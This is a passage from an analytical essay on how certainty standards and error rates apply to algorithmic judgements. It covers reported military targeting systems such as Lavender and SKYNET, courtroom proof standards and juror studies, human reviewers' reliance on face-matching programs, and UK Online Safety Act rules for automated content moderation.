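
Many published tests omit the numbers that this calculation needs. Russell (2020), in *Machine Learning Fairness in Justice Systems*, points out that studies of the tools American courts use to predict reoffending usually report only the area under the ROC curve. This area is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender scores higher than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, and it does not depend on the base rate. One such study, of a tool for young offenders in Hennepin County, Minnesota, did not mention false positives or false negatives.

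### The false positive rate that a standard requires

An army that has chosen a precision P can rearrange Bayes' rule to find the false positive rate it needs:

f = (1 − m) × b/(1 − b) × (1 − P)/P.

For a precision of 90% where one person in 100 is a fighter, this is 0.9 × 1/99 × 1/9, or about 0.1%. With the miss rate still at 10%, the highest acceptable false positive rates are:

| Base rate | For 50% precision | For 90% precision | For 99% precision |
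|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 22.5% | 2.5% | 0.23% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.91% | 0.10% | 0.009% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.09% | 0.01% | 0.0009% |

These limits are on the high side, because an army that raises its threshold to flag fewer civilians also misses more fighters. If the miss rate rose from 10% to 50%, the limit for 90% precision when 1 in 100 people is a fighter would fall from 0.10% to 0.06%. Low limits also take a lot of testing to verify. To be 95% sure that the false positive rate is below 0.1%, the army would have to test about 3,000 known civilians without flagging any of them. For 0.01%, it would need about 30,000.

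The army must also know the base rate, and fighters don't report themselves to census takers. It can estimate the rate from the number of flags if it trusts its error rates. The share of people flagged is b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f, so

b = (share flagged − f) / (1 − m − f).

If the program flags 1.89% of a new town, the base rate is (0.0189 − 0.01)/0.89, or 1%. But this estimate is very sensitive to f, the share of civilians the program flags. If f is really 1.5% in this town, the base rate is only 0.4%, and if f is 0.5%, the base rate is about 1.6%. An army that doesn't know the base rate should therefore calculate its precision for the whole plausible range. With the original error rates, a base rate between 1% and 5% means a precision between 48% and 83%.

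### Two meanings of "false positive rate"

Wolf, like others, uses "false positive rate" for the share of flagged people who are civilians, which statisticians call the false discovery rate. The same article also uses the phrase in its statistical sense, the share of civilians who are flagged, when comparing methods of classifying people. In Wolf's city of 10,000 fighters and 90,000 civilians, a rate of one in 100 means 900 wrongly listed civilians in the statistical sense but about 50 if it is a false discovery rate.

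The same ambiguity affects the best-known figure about a real targeting system. +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024) relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the Israeli army used Lavender to rate most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be militants, and that at its peak the system marked 37,000 people as potential targets. They also said the army knew the system made errors in about 10% of cases.

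The Israeli military disputes this account. In a statement published as The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It called the system a database for comparing intelligence sources and said that analysts must examine each target independently. Elliott's *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) suggests that both accounts could be partly true, because the military may be describing how officers were meant to use the tools and the sources how they did use them. A former military lawyer who replied to Elliott warned against relying on unnamed sources. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says outsiders cannot fully verify the claims without access to the military's systems. The reported numbers still show how far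 apart the two meanings are.

| "10%" as a share of | Civilians wrongly marked |
|---|---|
| The 37,000 people marked | 3,700 |
| All the civilians rated | About 230,000 |

The second reading is impossible, because 230,000 people cannot fit on a list of 37,000. The first also matches how the army reportedly got its figure, by checking a random sample of several hundred people the system had already selected. On the first reading, the false positive rate in the statistical sense is about 3,700 in 2.3 million, or 0.16%, so "10% error" and "0.16% error" could describe the same list. A system with a false positive rate of 1%, which sounds excellent, would have marked about 23,000 civilians.

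Even the 3,700 is uncertain. If the sample had 300 people, the true share of errors could be from 7% to 14%, or about 2,600 to 5,200 people. The figure also depends on what the checkers counted as an error. +972 Magazine describes the check as a test of whether people were affiliated with Hamas, but elsewhere describes the 10% as people outside Hamas's military wing. One source said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers. If the checkers accepted people like these as correct, more than 10% of the list would have been civilians under the law of war. A sample of marked people also could not show how many militants the system had missed.

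### The people nearest the cutoff

According to Human Rights Watch (2024), Israeli officers reportedly set Lavender's threshold themselves. A senior officer told +972 Magazine that on days without enough targets, the army attacked at a lower threshold. An error rate measured at the higher threshold would not apply to the people added by lowering it. As with Wolf's looser rule, civilians could be a much larger share of those people than of the whole list.

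The army's own system shows the same effect. These are the people in its test, grouped by score:

| Score | Fighters | Civilians | Share who are fighters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 or more | 50 | 9 | 85% |
| 80 up to 95 | 30 | 18 | 63% |
| 60 up to 80 | 15 | 63 | 19% |

At a threshold of 60, the precision is 51%, so an army that required only that most flagged people be fighters could choose 60. It would then attack the 78 people in the bottom group, four in five of whom are civilians. The overall precision doesn't show this because it averages them with higher-scoring people, who are more likely to be fighters.

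The cost formula applies to the people nearest the cutoff. Lowering the threshold from 80 to 60 adds only those 78 people, since the fighters who scored above 95 would be on the list either way. The army should therefore ask whether attacking those 78 is worth the expected cost.

Certainty standards also apply to each case separately. A judge can't convict a defendant on weak proof because the proof against the previous ten was strong, and the doubt rule in Article 50(1) protects any person whose status is in doubt, whoever else is on the list. But one of +972 Magazine's sources said officers did not need to be sure the machine was right about a particular person, because "statistically it's fine".

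Averages matter when lawmakers choose a standard of proof. In *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982), a case about ending parents' rights to their children, the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that standards of proof reflect the risk of error in "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". It also said courts must fix the standard in advance, so both sides know how they will share that risk. Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting, wanted courts to consider the particulars of each case. On the majority's view, a legislature decides how sure a court must be by looking at a whole class of cases, and the court must then meet that standard in every case.

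An army can't measure certainty exactly at the cutoff, because few people have any one score. It has to use a group just above the cutoff, and the smaller the group, the less reliable the estimate. In the group scoring from 80 up to 95, 30 of 48 people were fighters, so the true share among such people could plausibly be from 48% to 75%. If the army needed 60%, these results would not show that the true share was high enough.

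### Why a 91% cutoff does not give ten to one

Many lawyers have understood Blackstone's remark as a goal for the ratio of errors. Justice William O. Douglas, writing outside his role on the Supreme Court in 1957, treated ten guilty people freed for each innocent person imprisoned as a constitutional guarantee. Michael Finkelstein wanted civil courts to aim for equal rates of error against both sides. But DeKay's *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* showed that a court applying a 91% cutoff could produce any ratio of errors. The ratio depends on how well the court distinguishes guilty from innocent defendants and on what proportion of defendants are guilty.

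For example, suppose that the police find strong evidence against 60% of guilty defendants and 2% of innocent ones, and that the court calculates every probability correctly and convicts at 91% or more. For 1,000 defendants, the results are:

| Guilty defendants | Chance of guilt with strong evidence | Chance of guilt without it | Whom the court convicts | Wrongful acquittals | Wrongful convictions |
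|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 88% | 9% | Nobody | 200 | 0 |
| 500 | 97% | 29% | Defendants facing strong evidence | 200 | 10 |
| 970 | Over 99% | 93% | Everybody | 0 | 30 |

The ratio is 20 to 1 in the middle row, and in the last row all the errors are wrongful convictions. Better evidence changes the ratio too. If 500 defendants are guilty and the police find strong evidence against 99% of them, the court wrongly acquits five people and wrongly convicts ten.

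DeKay concludes that the mistake is to want a particular ratio of errors, and that probability cutoffs are sound.

The army can't choose both a certainty cutoff and a ratio of errors. At a threshold of 95, its system misses 50 fighters and flags nine civilians, or about 5.6 missed fighters for each flagged civilian. In a town where only ten of the 1,000 people screened are fighters, the system will miss about five fighters and flag about ten civilians. The ratio falls to about 0.5, although the threshold and both error rates are the same.

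### Searching 55 million phones

Precision falls most when targets are extremely rare. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) is a set of leaked slides, dated June 2012, in which analysts at the US National Security Agency (NSA) described a search for al-Qaeda couriers. They searched about 55 million phones seen in Pakistan for people who used their phones and travelled as known couriers did.

The analysts had seven phones of known couriers. They trained a program on six of them and on 100,000 random phones, which they assumed did not belong to couriers, then tested whether it could pick out the seventh. They did this seven times, leaving out a different courier phone each time. At the threshold where the program missed half the couriers, it flagged 0.18% of the random phones. The analysts then added phone numbers from intelligence reports containing the word "courier", and the false positive rate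 fell to 0.008%.

Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* calculated that a false positive rate of 0.18% would flag about 99,000 of the 55 million phones by mistake. A rate of 0.008% would still flag 4,400. Nobody has published the number of couriers. If there were 1,000, the program would have caught 500, and its precision would have been 0.5% at the higher rate and 10% at the lower one. For half of the flagged phones to belong to couriers, the false positive rate would have had to be about 0.0009%, or less than one phone in the 100,000 that the analysts tested.

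The rates were also uncertain. A rate of 0.008% in 100,000 phones is eight phones. With seven known couriers, a measured miss rate of about half is consistent with a true rate from roughly 10% to 90%. Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* reports that the data scientist Patrick Ball called the NSA's methods "ridiculously optimistic" because of a flaw in how it trained the program.

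The analysts also ranked the phones by score. Six of the top 100 were already under surveillance, compared with an expected 0.13 in a random 100 active phones. The analysts took this result, 46 times better than chance, as a sign that they were on the right track, but the agency had no recorded reason to watch the other 94. They thought the highest-scoring phone that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmed Zaidan, an Al Jazeera journalist. A journalist who covers militants may well travel much as a courier does.

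The slides contain no evidence that anyone used the scores to choose whom to kill. SC Magazine doubted the claim that SKYNET had killed thousands of people, and Popular Science pointed out that the slides were old and that later versions could have been very different.

### Which group to count

Before the analysts built the program with the 0.18% rate, they tried a simpler one that looked for phones close to the couriers' average. In early experiments, when its two error rates were equal, each was between 10% and 20%. The analysts then changed only the comparison group, testing the same couriers against phones seen in Pakistan and never outside Pakistan and Afghanistan, and the program did much worse. Presumably, phones from farther away had been easy to tell apart from the couriers'.

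Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. As the English logician John Venn noted in the 19th century, every person belongs to countless groups, and the frequency of a trait usually differs between them. Suppose that fighters are 10% of everyone in the man's town, 25% of its men aged 18 to 40 and 2% of its taxi drivers. If he is a 30-year-old taxi driver, he belongs to all three groups. If a score like his is 15 times as likely for a fighter as for a non-fighter in every group, he has a 63%, 83% or 23% chance of being a fighter, depending on which group's rate the army uses.

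The error rates differ between groups too. At a threshold of 80, the army's system flags 40% of civilian taxi drivers, compared with 3% of all civilians. If it flags 80% of the fighters who drive taxis, a fighter who drives a taxi is only twice as likely to be flagged as a civilian who does. If 2% of taxi drivers are fighters, a flagged taxi driver has a 4% chance of being one, but an officer using the figures for the whole town would estimate 75%.

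A common answer is to use the narrowest group with good enough data, but narrower groups have fewer members, so their rates are less certain. The system flagged 12 of the 30 civilian taxi drivers in the test, so the true rate at which it flags such drivers could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 58%. If the army keeps adding details, the group will eventually contain only the man himself, whose status is unknown.

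American courts faced the problem in *United States v. Shonubi*. Customs officers at New York's Kennedy airport caught Charles Shonubi, a Nigerian citizen, with 427 grams of heroin in balloons in his digestive tract. His sentence depended on the total amount he had smuggled, including on seven earlier trips from which there were no drugs to weigh. The trial judge estimated the total partly from the loads of 117 other Nigerians caught smuggling heroin the same way at the same airport. In 1997 the appeals court rejected the estimate and required specific evidence about what Shonubi himself had carried. Shonubi was also a toll collector on the George Washington Bridge. Toll collectors are plainly the wrong group for estimating his loads, but there is no formula for deciding which groups are relevant.

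If an organisation can choose the group after seeing the results, it can pick the one that suits it. The army could prevent this by naming the groups in advance and attacking only if the man passes the cutoff in every group for which it has enough data. This would give him the benefit of any doubt about the right group, just as Article 50(1) requires when there is doubt about his status.

### Whether a group's rate is fair to the individual

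Many people would still object to using the base rate. The man's chance of being a fighter is 13% in one town and 94% in another because of what his neighbours do. Human Rights Watch argues that rating a whole population creates presumptions about who is a lawful target, when the law of war presumes that people are civilians. In the gatecrasher case, the head count was the only evidence against each spectator. Here the army has other evidence, but if it uses the base rate, it still judges the man partly by other people's conduct.

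One reply is that officers who ignore the base rate end up guessing one instead. An officer who learns that a man's score is 15 times as likely for a fighter as for a civilian, and concludes that he is 94% likely to be a fighter, has assumed that half the town are fighters. If only one person in 100 is a fighter, that assumption could get a civilian killed. Targets are rare in most populations that armies, police forces and platforms screen, so taking the base rate into account usually helps the person flagged.

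Another reply is that almost all evidence depends on what other people have done. A court trusts an eyewitness partly because witnesses in similar conditions are usually right, and a person's score is high because their records resemble those of past fighters. A ban on information about groups would therefore exclude most evidence. This doesn't justify using every group, though, because people choose to join a convoy of armed men but don't choose their ethnicity or birthplace.

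Differences in base rates between racial groups make this difficult in practice. Russell cites figures for a risk-assessment tool in Virginia, where the base rate was 33.0% for Black youths and 19.9% for white youths. He also imagines a program that predicts a 40% risk for everyone it classes as high-risk, when the true rates among them are 50% for Black people and 30% for white people. The program overstates the risk for white people, who suffer more false positives, and understates it for Black people.

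A program that takes the difference into account has another problem. Suppose its precision is 60% and its miss rate 40% in both of the Virginia groups, so that a flag is equally likely to be correct in either group. The formula for the required false positive rate then gives 20% for Black youths and 10% for white youths. Black youths who would not have reoffended are therefore twice as likely to be flagged as their white counterparts. Unless the program is perfect or the base rates are equal, its precision, miss rate and false positive rate can't all be the same in both groups.

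On Long's account of fairness, the 20% and the 10% need not be unfair if the threshold gives each person's interests proper weight. Russell thinks no algorithm can settle which errors to accept and the affected communities should help decide. Both would have to deal with the flaw Long noticed in the COMPAS data, since these base rates also depend on recorded offences. Russell attributes the difference between the groups largely to structural racism, including how the police operate.

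The objection is strongest when the base rate is high. Under a 91% standard, the evidence about the man himself must be at least 10 × (1 − b)/b times as likely if he is a fighter as if he is a civilian, where b is the base rate of fighters. That is 990 times if one person in 100 is a fighter, ten times if half are, and only 1.1 times if nine in ten are. In the last case almost any suspicious detail would be enough, and with a base rate above 91% the army would need no evidence about him at all. The same thing happens in the prison yard case, and it is why the court in the earlier example convicted everybody when 970 of the 1,000 defendants were guilty.

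An army could avoid this result by treating any base rate above 50% as if it were 50%. However high the base rate, it would then need evidence about the man that is at least ten times as likely for a fighter as for a civilian. A low base rate would still raise that requirement. The drawback is that the army would sometimes have to hold its fire even when the man is very likely a fighter. For example, where nine people in ten are fighters, evidence five times as likely for a fighter makes him 98% likely to be one, but it would not meet the requirement.

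## How people apply certainty standards, with and without numbers

Critics of verbal certainty standards argue that words let each judge and juror apply their own threshold. Critics of numerical standards respond that percentages mislead the people who use them. Lawyers and psychologists have tested both claims, mostly with questionnaires and written or recorded cases.

### How judges translate the words

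For *Burdens of Proof* (1982), the legal scholar C. M. A. McCauliff asked every federal judge in the United States to place nine legal phrases on a scale from 0% to 100%. At least 153 judges rated each phrase. *Legal Standards by the Numbers* reports how 124 federal and state trial judges rated six standards in the same way between 2007 and 2012. The last column shows the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical answer was from the average.

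| Standard | Average, 1981 | Average, 2007 to 2012 | Spread, 2007 to 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | 30% | 42% | 22.5 points |
| Probable cause | 45% | 50% | 16.6 points |
| Preponderance of the evidence | 55% | 54% | 5.4 points |
| Clear and convincing evidence | 75% | 73% | 10.6 points |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | 90% | 90% | 7.0 points |

The averages for the three trial standards hardly changed in 30 years, and the 90% average for reasonable doubt is close to the 91% derived from Blackstone's ratio. The judges disagreed much more about the standards police officers apply.

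Individual judges differed widely from the averages. Of the 171 who put a figure on reasonable doubt in 1981, 14 chose 80%, 56 chose 90%, 31 chose 95% and 21 chose 100%. If a defendant was 93% likely to be guilty, the judges who chose 80% or 90% would convict and those who chose 95% or 100% would acquit. A judge who required a 100% probability of guilt could never convict anybody. But one judge explained that a court should first discard unreasonable doubts and then require everything that remains to point to guilt. On that reading, 100% is not a probability of guilt, which fits the third position better than the first.

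Judges disagreed even about "more probable than not", which nearly states a number. Ten of 174 judges put it below 50%, and 32 put it at 60% or more. Thirty-six of 166 judges put probable cause above 50%, so they would require more certainty for a search than the civil standard requires for a verdict. In a smaller survey of ten New York federal judges, which McCauliff reproduces, one judge rated "clear, unequivocal and convincing" evidence at 90% and proof beyond reasonable doubt at 85%, the reverse of their legal order.

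Many judges disliked assigning percentages to the standards. Some wrote to McCauliff that the standards call for qualitative judgement, that a percentage changes its meaning with the context, or that a phrase means little without a case to decide. In another survey, of about 400 judges, nearly all rejected the use of percentages in trials. The surveys therefore show only how judges translate a phrase when asked, and a judge who writes 90% may convict at 80% or at 97%.

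### What jurors do with the words

*Quantifying Burdens of Proof* (Simon and Mahan, 1971) describes an experiment that gets closer to actual decisions. Participants listened to a recorded trial lasting about 40 minutes. Half then voted guilty or not guilty, and the others marked on a bar how likely it was that the defendant had committed the act.

Researchers can compare the two halves to infer a threshold that no juror stated. Suppose 30% of the first half vote to convict, and 30% of the second half put the probability of guilt at 80% or more. If the two halves are alike, jurors seem to convict when they think that probability is about 80% or higher. The inference assumes that a juror's verdict depends only on the probability of guilt, which supporters of the third position deny.

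Mock jurors' thresholds range from less than 50% to 100%, according to Pi and colleagues, and averages also differ widely between studies. The opinion in *Vargas v. Keane* (1996), reproduced on the legal website Alexi, includes a small survey in which jurors' average thresholds ranged from 79.4% to 93.9% across differently worded instructions on reasonable doubt. The opinion calls most of these averages "relatively close", but under the cost formula the lowest implies that a wrongful conviction is about four times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, and the highest about 15 times.

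The same juror may also use different thresholds for different defendants. *Reasonable Doubt Ratcheting* (Conklin) concludes that jurors demand more proof to convict a defendant they sympathise with and less to convict one they dislike. The second position recommends a threshold that varies with the circumstances, but its supporters do not count sympathy among them.

### Giving jurors a number

Dorothy Kagehiro and W. Clark Stanton tested whether different definitions of the standard of proof change verdicts in civil disputes. Some mock jurors received legal definitions of preponderance, clear and convincing evidence, or proof beyond reasonable doubt. Others received the standard as a probability, alone or with the legal definition. Kagehiro's review, *Defining the Standard of Proof in Jury Instructions* (1990), reports that among jurors who received numbers, verdicts for the plaintiff became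 rarer as the standard became stricter, as the law intends. The legal definitions alone did not have this effect.

Pi and colleagues rely partly on such experiments to argue that judges should give juries a number. They also reject the usual verbal alternatives. Some courts define a reasonable doubt as one for which a juror can give a reason. But a juror can invent a reason in any case, for example that the defendant has an unknown twin, and an honest juror may have a serious doubt that they cannot put into words. Other courts define it as the doubt a reasonable person would have, which either includes the tiniest doubt or leaves open how large the doubt must be. Many American courts discourage trial judges from defining the phrase. Judges often quote Blackstone's ratio with approval, but courts have refused defendants' requests to include it in jury instructions, as an Indiana court did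 in 1887.

A number helps only if jurors apply it accurately. Pi and colleagues suggest correcting for predictable mistakes. If jurors apply a threshold nine-tenths as high as the one the judge gives them, a legislature that wants 80% should have judges say 88.9%, because 0.889 × 0.9 is 0.80. But with the same bias, even an instruction of 100% would produce a threshold of only 90%, so no instruction could bring jurors up to the 91% derived from Blackstone's ratio.

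Lariviere (2015), however, found in a Canadian master's thesis, *Mock jurors made mistakes assigning liability*, that mock jurors set aside the civil standard even when both the standard and the evidence were clear and precise. A numerical standard also fixes only the cutoff. Jurors who share a cutoff of 90% may still disagree about whether a defendant's guilt is 70% or 95% likely. Tribe's warning about false precision applies more to these estimates than to the cutoff.

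The experiments support the first position on one important point, that jurors can follow a number better than the legal phrases. These studies don't show that numerical instructions produce more correct verdicts. Testing that would require cases in which the researchers knew who was guilty.

### Receiving a probability and estimating one

National security officials work with probabilities more often than jurors do, and many prefer vague words because they fear that numbers will make people overconfident. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this concern in survey experiments with national security professionals. Those who received assessments as numbers were less willing to support risky actions, and more willing to gather further information, than those who received words. But when participants estimated the probabilities themselves,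 using numbers increased their overconfidence, particularly among the least accurate.

A later study by Jeffrey Friedman, described by ScienceBlog, found a similar weakness in national security officials. When they rated a statement as certainly true or certainly false, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. About 96% of them would have scored better if they had been less confident in every answer. They also tended to confirm possibilities put to them rather than reject them. A roughly two-minute briefing on how overconfident earlier groups had been improved the results.

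These findings matter for doubt rules because an officer who feels certain that the man on the list is a fighter may be wrong far more often than the officer expects. The officer's own certainty is therefore a poor test of whether doubt exists. Giving the officer a probability that the army has tested seems safer than asking the officer to estimate a percentage. However, the officials in these studies were answering survey questions and had no reason to fear for their troops.

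### How far experts disagree about civilian deaths

Schmitt and Schauss's inequality requires a commander to compare the value of an attack with the harm of a mistake. The best evidence on whether commanders would do this consistently comes from research on proportionality, which requires a similar comparison. In *Unreliable Protection*, De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020) gave participants two written wartime scenarios and asked how much civilian harm would be legitimate in each. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, they surveyed 289 academic experts on the law and ethics of war from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public.

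De Wijze and colleagues checked whether people in each group agreed with one another, responded to the factors that should matter, and resisted irrelevant influences. Unlike the public, the academics and officers responded to the relevant factors. They also understood the principle in the abstract, but neither group came reasonably close to agreeing on how to apply it. Israeli officers accepted fewer civilian deaths than American officers did.

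This result weakens the second position. Two officers can agree that a more valuable target justifies a lower threshold and still set very different thresholds. An army could remove the difference by fixing the value of each kind of target in advance, but then individual commanders would no longer adjust the threshold to each case.

Two scenarios can't show how often experts disagree overall. The committee that proposed the reasonable-commander test expected agreement in many clear cases, and researchers would need to test a range of easy and hard cases to check whether it was right. The experts also answered without intelligence briefings, legal advisers or discussion with colleagues, any of which might have reduced their disagreement.

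A follow-up article, *In Bello Proportionality*, argues that such wide disagreement casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give soldiers practical guidance. It proposes approaching proportionality through virtue ethics, which starts from good character rather than from rules or results. Amichai Cohen, a law professor quoted by the Israel Democracy Institute, would instead have the law focus on how an army reaches its decision and how it investigates civilian harm afterwards, which is close to the fourth position.

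None of this measures how sure officers need to be that a target is military. Proportionality scenarios take for granted that it is. Roblyer (2009) ran two experiments with military officers and defence civilians to test a model with three inputs: the target's value, the expected civilian casualties and whether the officer's side is winning. The model does not include certainty about the target's identity. Phrases such as "reasonable certainty" and "near certainty" therefore seem to lack even the survey evidence that exists for "beyond reasonable doubt".

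### What a machine's answer does to a reviewer

Reviewers have thresholds too. A person comparing two faces must decide how similar they have to look to count as a match, and that cutoff can move even when the person's ability to tell faces apart does not change. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020), Howard and colleagues found that volunteers who saw a label giving an earlier decision about a pair of faces distinguished matches from non-matches as well as volunteers without labels, but the labels moved their similarity judgements by a full step on the response scale. An officer who sees the word "fighter" before reading a man's records may likewise need less evidence to agree with that label.

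A program's similarity score seems to influence people less than its yes-or-no decision. In *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, 2024), some participants saw a highly accurate program's score and others saw only its decision. The two groups were equally accurate, but those who saw only the decision leaned towards "match" and were overconfident about difficult pairs of faces.

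In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) asked 149 online participants to compare a robber's photo with photos of three innocent men, who were randomly assigned scores of 98, 90 and 84. On a scale of 1 to 7, participants gave the man with the highest score an average similarity rating of 4.2 and the man with the lowest score 3.2. The scores did not affect whom they identified, and each man received about a third of the identifications. In a second task, however, participants chose a man about twice as often as the others when told he had committed similar crimes. Although all of the men in both tasks were innocent, 74% of participants identified someone in the first task and 57% did in the second.

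In the last of three experiments in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), 75 people in Germany judged pairs of faces with the help of a program that was right more than 90% of the time. When its advice was wrong, their accuracy fell by 29 percentage points. Showing a similarity score with the program's decision raised overall accuracy by about one point and made people more certain, but did not help them reject wrong advice. The scores for wrong answers were mostly near the program's cutoff, which could have warned people to look more carefully.

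People also reject good advice. In *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022), participants overruled many of a face-matching program's correct decisions. They also often failed to correct its mistakes, even on pairs that people usually judge correctly, and ended up less accurate than the program alone. In Kokje and colleagues' experiments, participants' average accuracy did not exceed the program's either, although some individuals' did.

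Human review can still be valuable when the program's mistakes do serious harm. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) examined false matches that face recognition programs produced at different settings. Reviewers accepted between 8.5% and 21% of the false matches, depending on the setting, and 67% of the true ones. If the army's reviewers did equally well, a list of 80 fighters and 27 civilians would shrink to about 54 fighters and between two and six civilians. Because reviewers' error rates varied with the setting, a reviewer's detection rate has to come from a test of that reviewer with that program at that threshold.

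In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. An army that makes officers write a justification for rejecting a name, but not for approving one, would create the same problem. The effect of time pressure is less clear. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, cites some experiments in which hurried people relied more on automation and others in which they relied on it less.

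### Deciding before seeing the advice

One safeguard is to make reviewers record their own view before they see the program's answer. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) used this order in an experiment comparing 236 West Point cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries. Each person had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then usually received advice attributed to an algorithm or a human analyst. They could then change their answer.

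On the easier images, where people could check the answer themselves, the researchers estimate that cadets followed wrong advice from the algorithm 8% of the time and the public 18%. These cases made up 3.9% and 9.0% of all trials with algorithmic advice, right or wrong. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the researchers described the algorithm as extensively tested and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. For the public, the description made almost no difference.

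Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the cadets' results but can't prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task, with 77% correct in practice against 52% for the public, and people who are almost guessing have less reason to reject advice.

The experiment's figure of about 45% for how often both groups rejected correct advice is probably misleading, because it appears to include people who were already right and kept their first answer. The public sample would have made roughly 1,580 easy judgements with algorithmic advice, and the percentage is based on 1,592, so the researchers do not seem to have removed those cases. The experiment is therefore better evidence about deference than about neglect.

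It also had no group that saw the advice first, so it can't show what difference the order made. Kokje and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which deciding first reduced reliance on wrong advice, but they call the evidence preliminary. Stewart and Kukucka recommend hiding scores until the reviewer has recorded a decision and documenting any later change. This may not prevent bias, but it lets a supervisor see when a reviewer changed an answer because of a score.

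Most participants in such experiments are not professionals and lose nothing by being careless. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found excessive reliance on automation and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the tasks. All four that did not find it used experts on tasks from their own work, and three others that did the same found only weak effects. But expertise does not fully protect against excessive reliance. Stewart and Kukucka describe an experiment in which fingerprint examiners received a program's candidate prints in random order and more often declared a match with whichever print came first.

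Supporters of the fourth position treat the reviewer as part of the method, so they think an army should test its officers and its program together and change the display if it misleads the officers. The first position has another problem, because an officer who decides before seeing the score then has two estimates to combine. If the officer thinks the man is 60% likely to be a fighter and the program's estimate is 63%, their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. Both estimates rest on the same phone and movement records, so the officer can't multiply their odds as if they were independent. The second estimate should raise the probability only to the extent that one of the two reflects evidence the other missed.

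## Certainty standards handed to machines: online content and threat reports

Judges, jurors and officers apply certainty standards to one case at a time. Large online platforms handle so many posts and conversations that a program has to make the first judgement, and sometimes the only one. In Britain, Parliament wrote the standard for these judgements, while OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote its own standard for reporting users to the police.

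### Reasonable grounds to infer

Section 192 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* governs how platforms decide whether content is illegal. It expressly covers judgements made by automated systems, with or without human moderators. Ofcom, the regulator that enforces the act, may consider whether those judgements follow the required approach. For a post by a bot, the platform considers the mental state of the person it can assume controls the bot, or of the actual controller if it knows who that is.

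Under the test, a platform needs grounds to infer every element of an offence, including what the poster knew or intended, but it doesn't need grounds to rule out a defence. If a historian posts pages from a terrorist manual to criticise it, British law may provide a defence, but a program that sees only the pages has no grounds to infer one, so the missing context counts against the post. Article 50(1) has the opposite effect in war, where an attacker's ignorance about a man protects that man.

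The information that a platform must consider depends partly on whether a person or a program reviews the post. A moderator could read the historian's other posts, while a program that checks only images could not. The same post might count as illegal when a program reviews it but lawful when a person does. This would reward platforms for using programs that process very little information. A court could limit the problem by also considering the platform's size and capacity, another factor in the section, and asking whether the company could have afforded a program that processes the context.

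Section 192 sets no numerical threshold and leaves open whether the inference must be more likely than not. A platform can have reasonable grounds to infer that a message is a real threat and also reasonable grounds to infer that it is a joke between friends. It must treat the message as illegal if it has grounds for the first inference, which suggests that the threshold could be below 50%. On a stricter reading, it is not reasonable to infer something that is probably false, so the threshold would be at least 50%.

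### A balance that platforms choose

In June 2025 Ofcom proposed that some larger platforms use "proactive technology", meaning automated systems that look for illegal content before anyone reports it. The technology lawyer Graham Smith quotes the draft at length in *Ofcom's Proactive Technology Measures* (SCL, 2025). It would require platforms to configure the technology for an "appropriate balance between precision and recall". Recall is the share of illegal content that the system catches, or one minus the miss rate.

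The draft listed factors for platforms to consider, including how common the illegal content is on the service, what share of detections are false, and how well later checks catch the mistakes. For child abuse, platforms also had to consider the importance of not sending false reports to the National Crime Agency. Ofcom gave no figure for any of these. A platform could aim to catch as much as possible and rely on later checks, or aim for fewer mistakes from the start. It could reject a technology whose false positives were "consistently high", but the draft didn't define "high".

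As an illustration, suppose two similar platforms each host 1,000 illegal posts and use the same tool at different thresholds.

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal posts caught | 950 | 700 |
| Precision | 40% | 90% |
| Lawful posts flagged | 1,425 | 78 |

Each service could argue that its balance was appropriate, although one flags 18 times as many lawful posts as the other. Ofcom accepted that its flexible approach could cause "significant variation" between services in the effect on free expression.

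Under the draft, platforms had to treat a flag as a "reason to suspect" that the post was illegal and review the post before removing it. It makes sense to set a weaker standard for review than for removal, much like using two cutoffs that leave a band for further inquiry. But people had to review only an "appropriate proportion" of the flagged posts, and the platform also chose that proportion. Graham Smith infers that another program could review the rest. If Platform A's staff checked a random fifth, a program would decide whether to remove 1,140 of the 1,425 lawful posts. The draft set no minimum accuracy for that program.

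Ofcom's later draft guidance on intimate images goes a little further. It concerns hash matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of each image with a list of known ones. Platforms would assign human reviewers based on documented evidence of the tool's performance, and adjust the assignment as they learn what mistakes it makes.

### Whether the rules are "prescribed by law"

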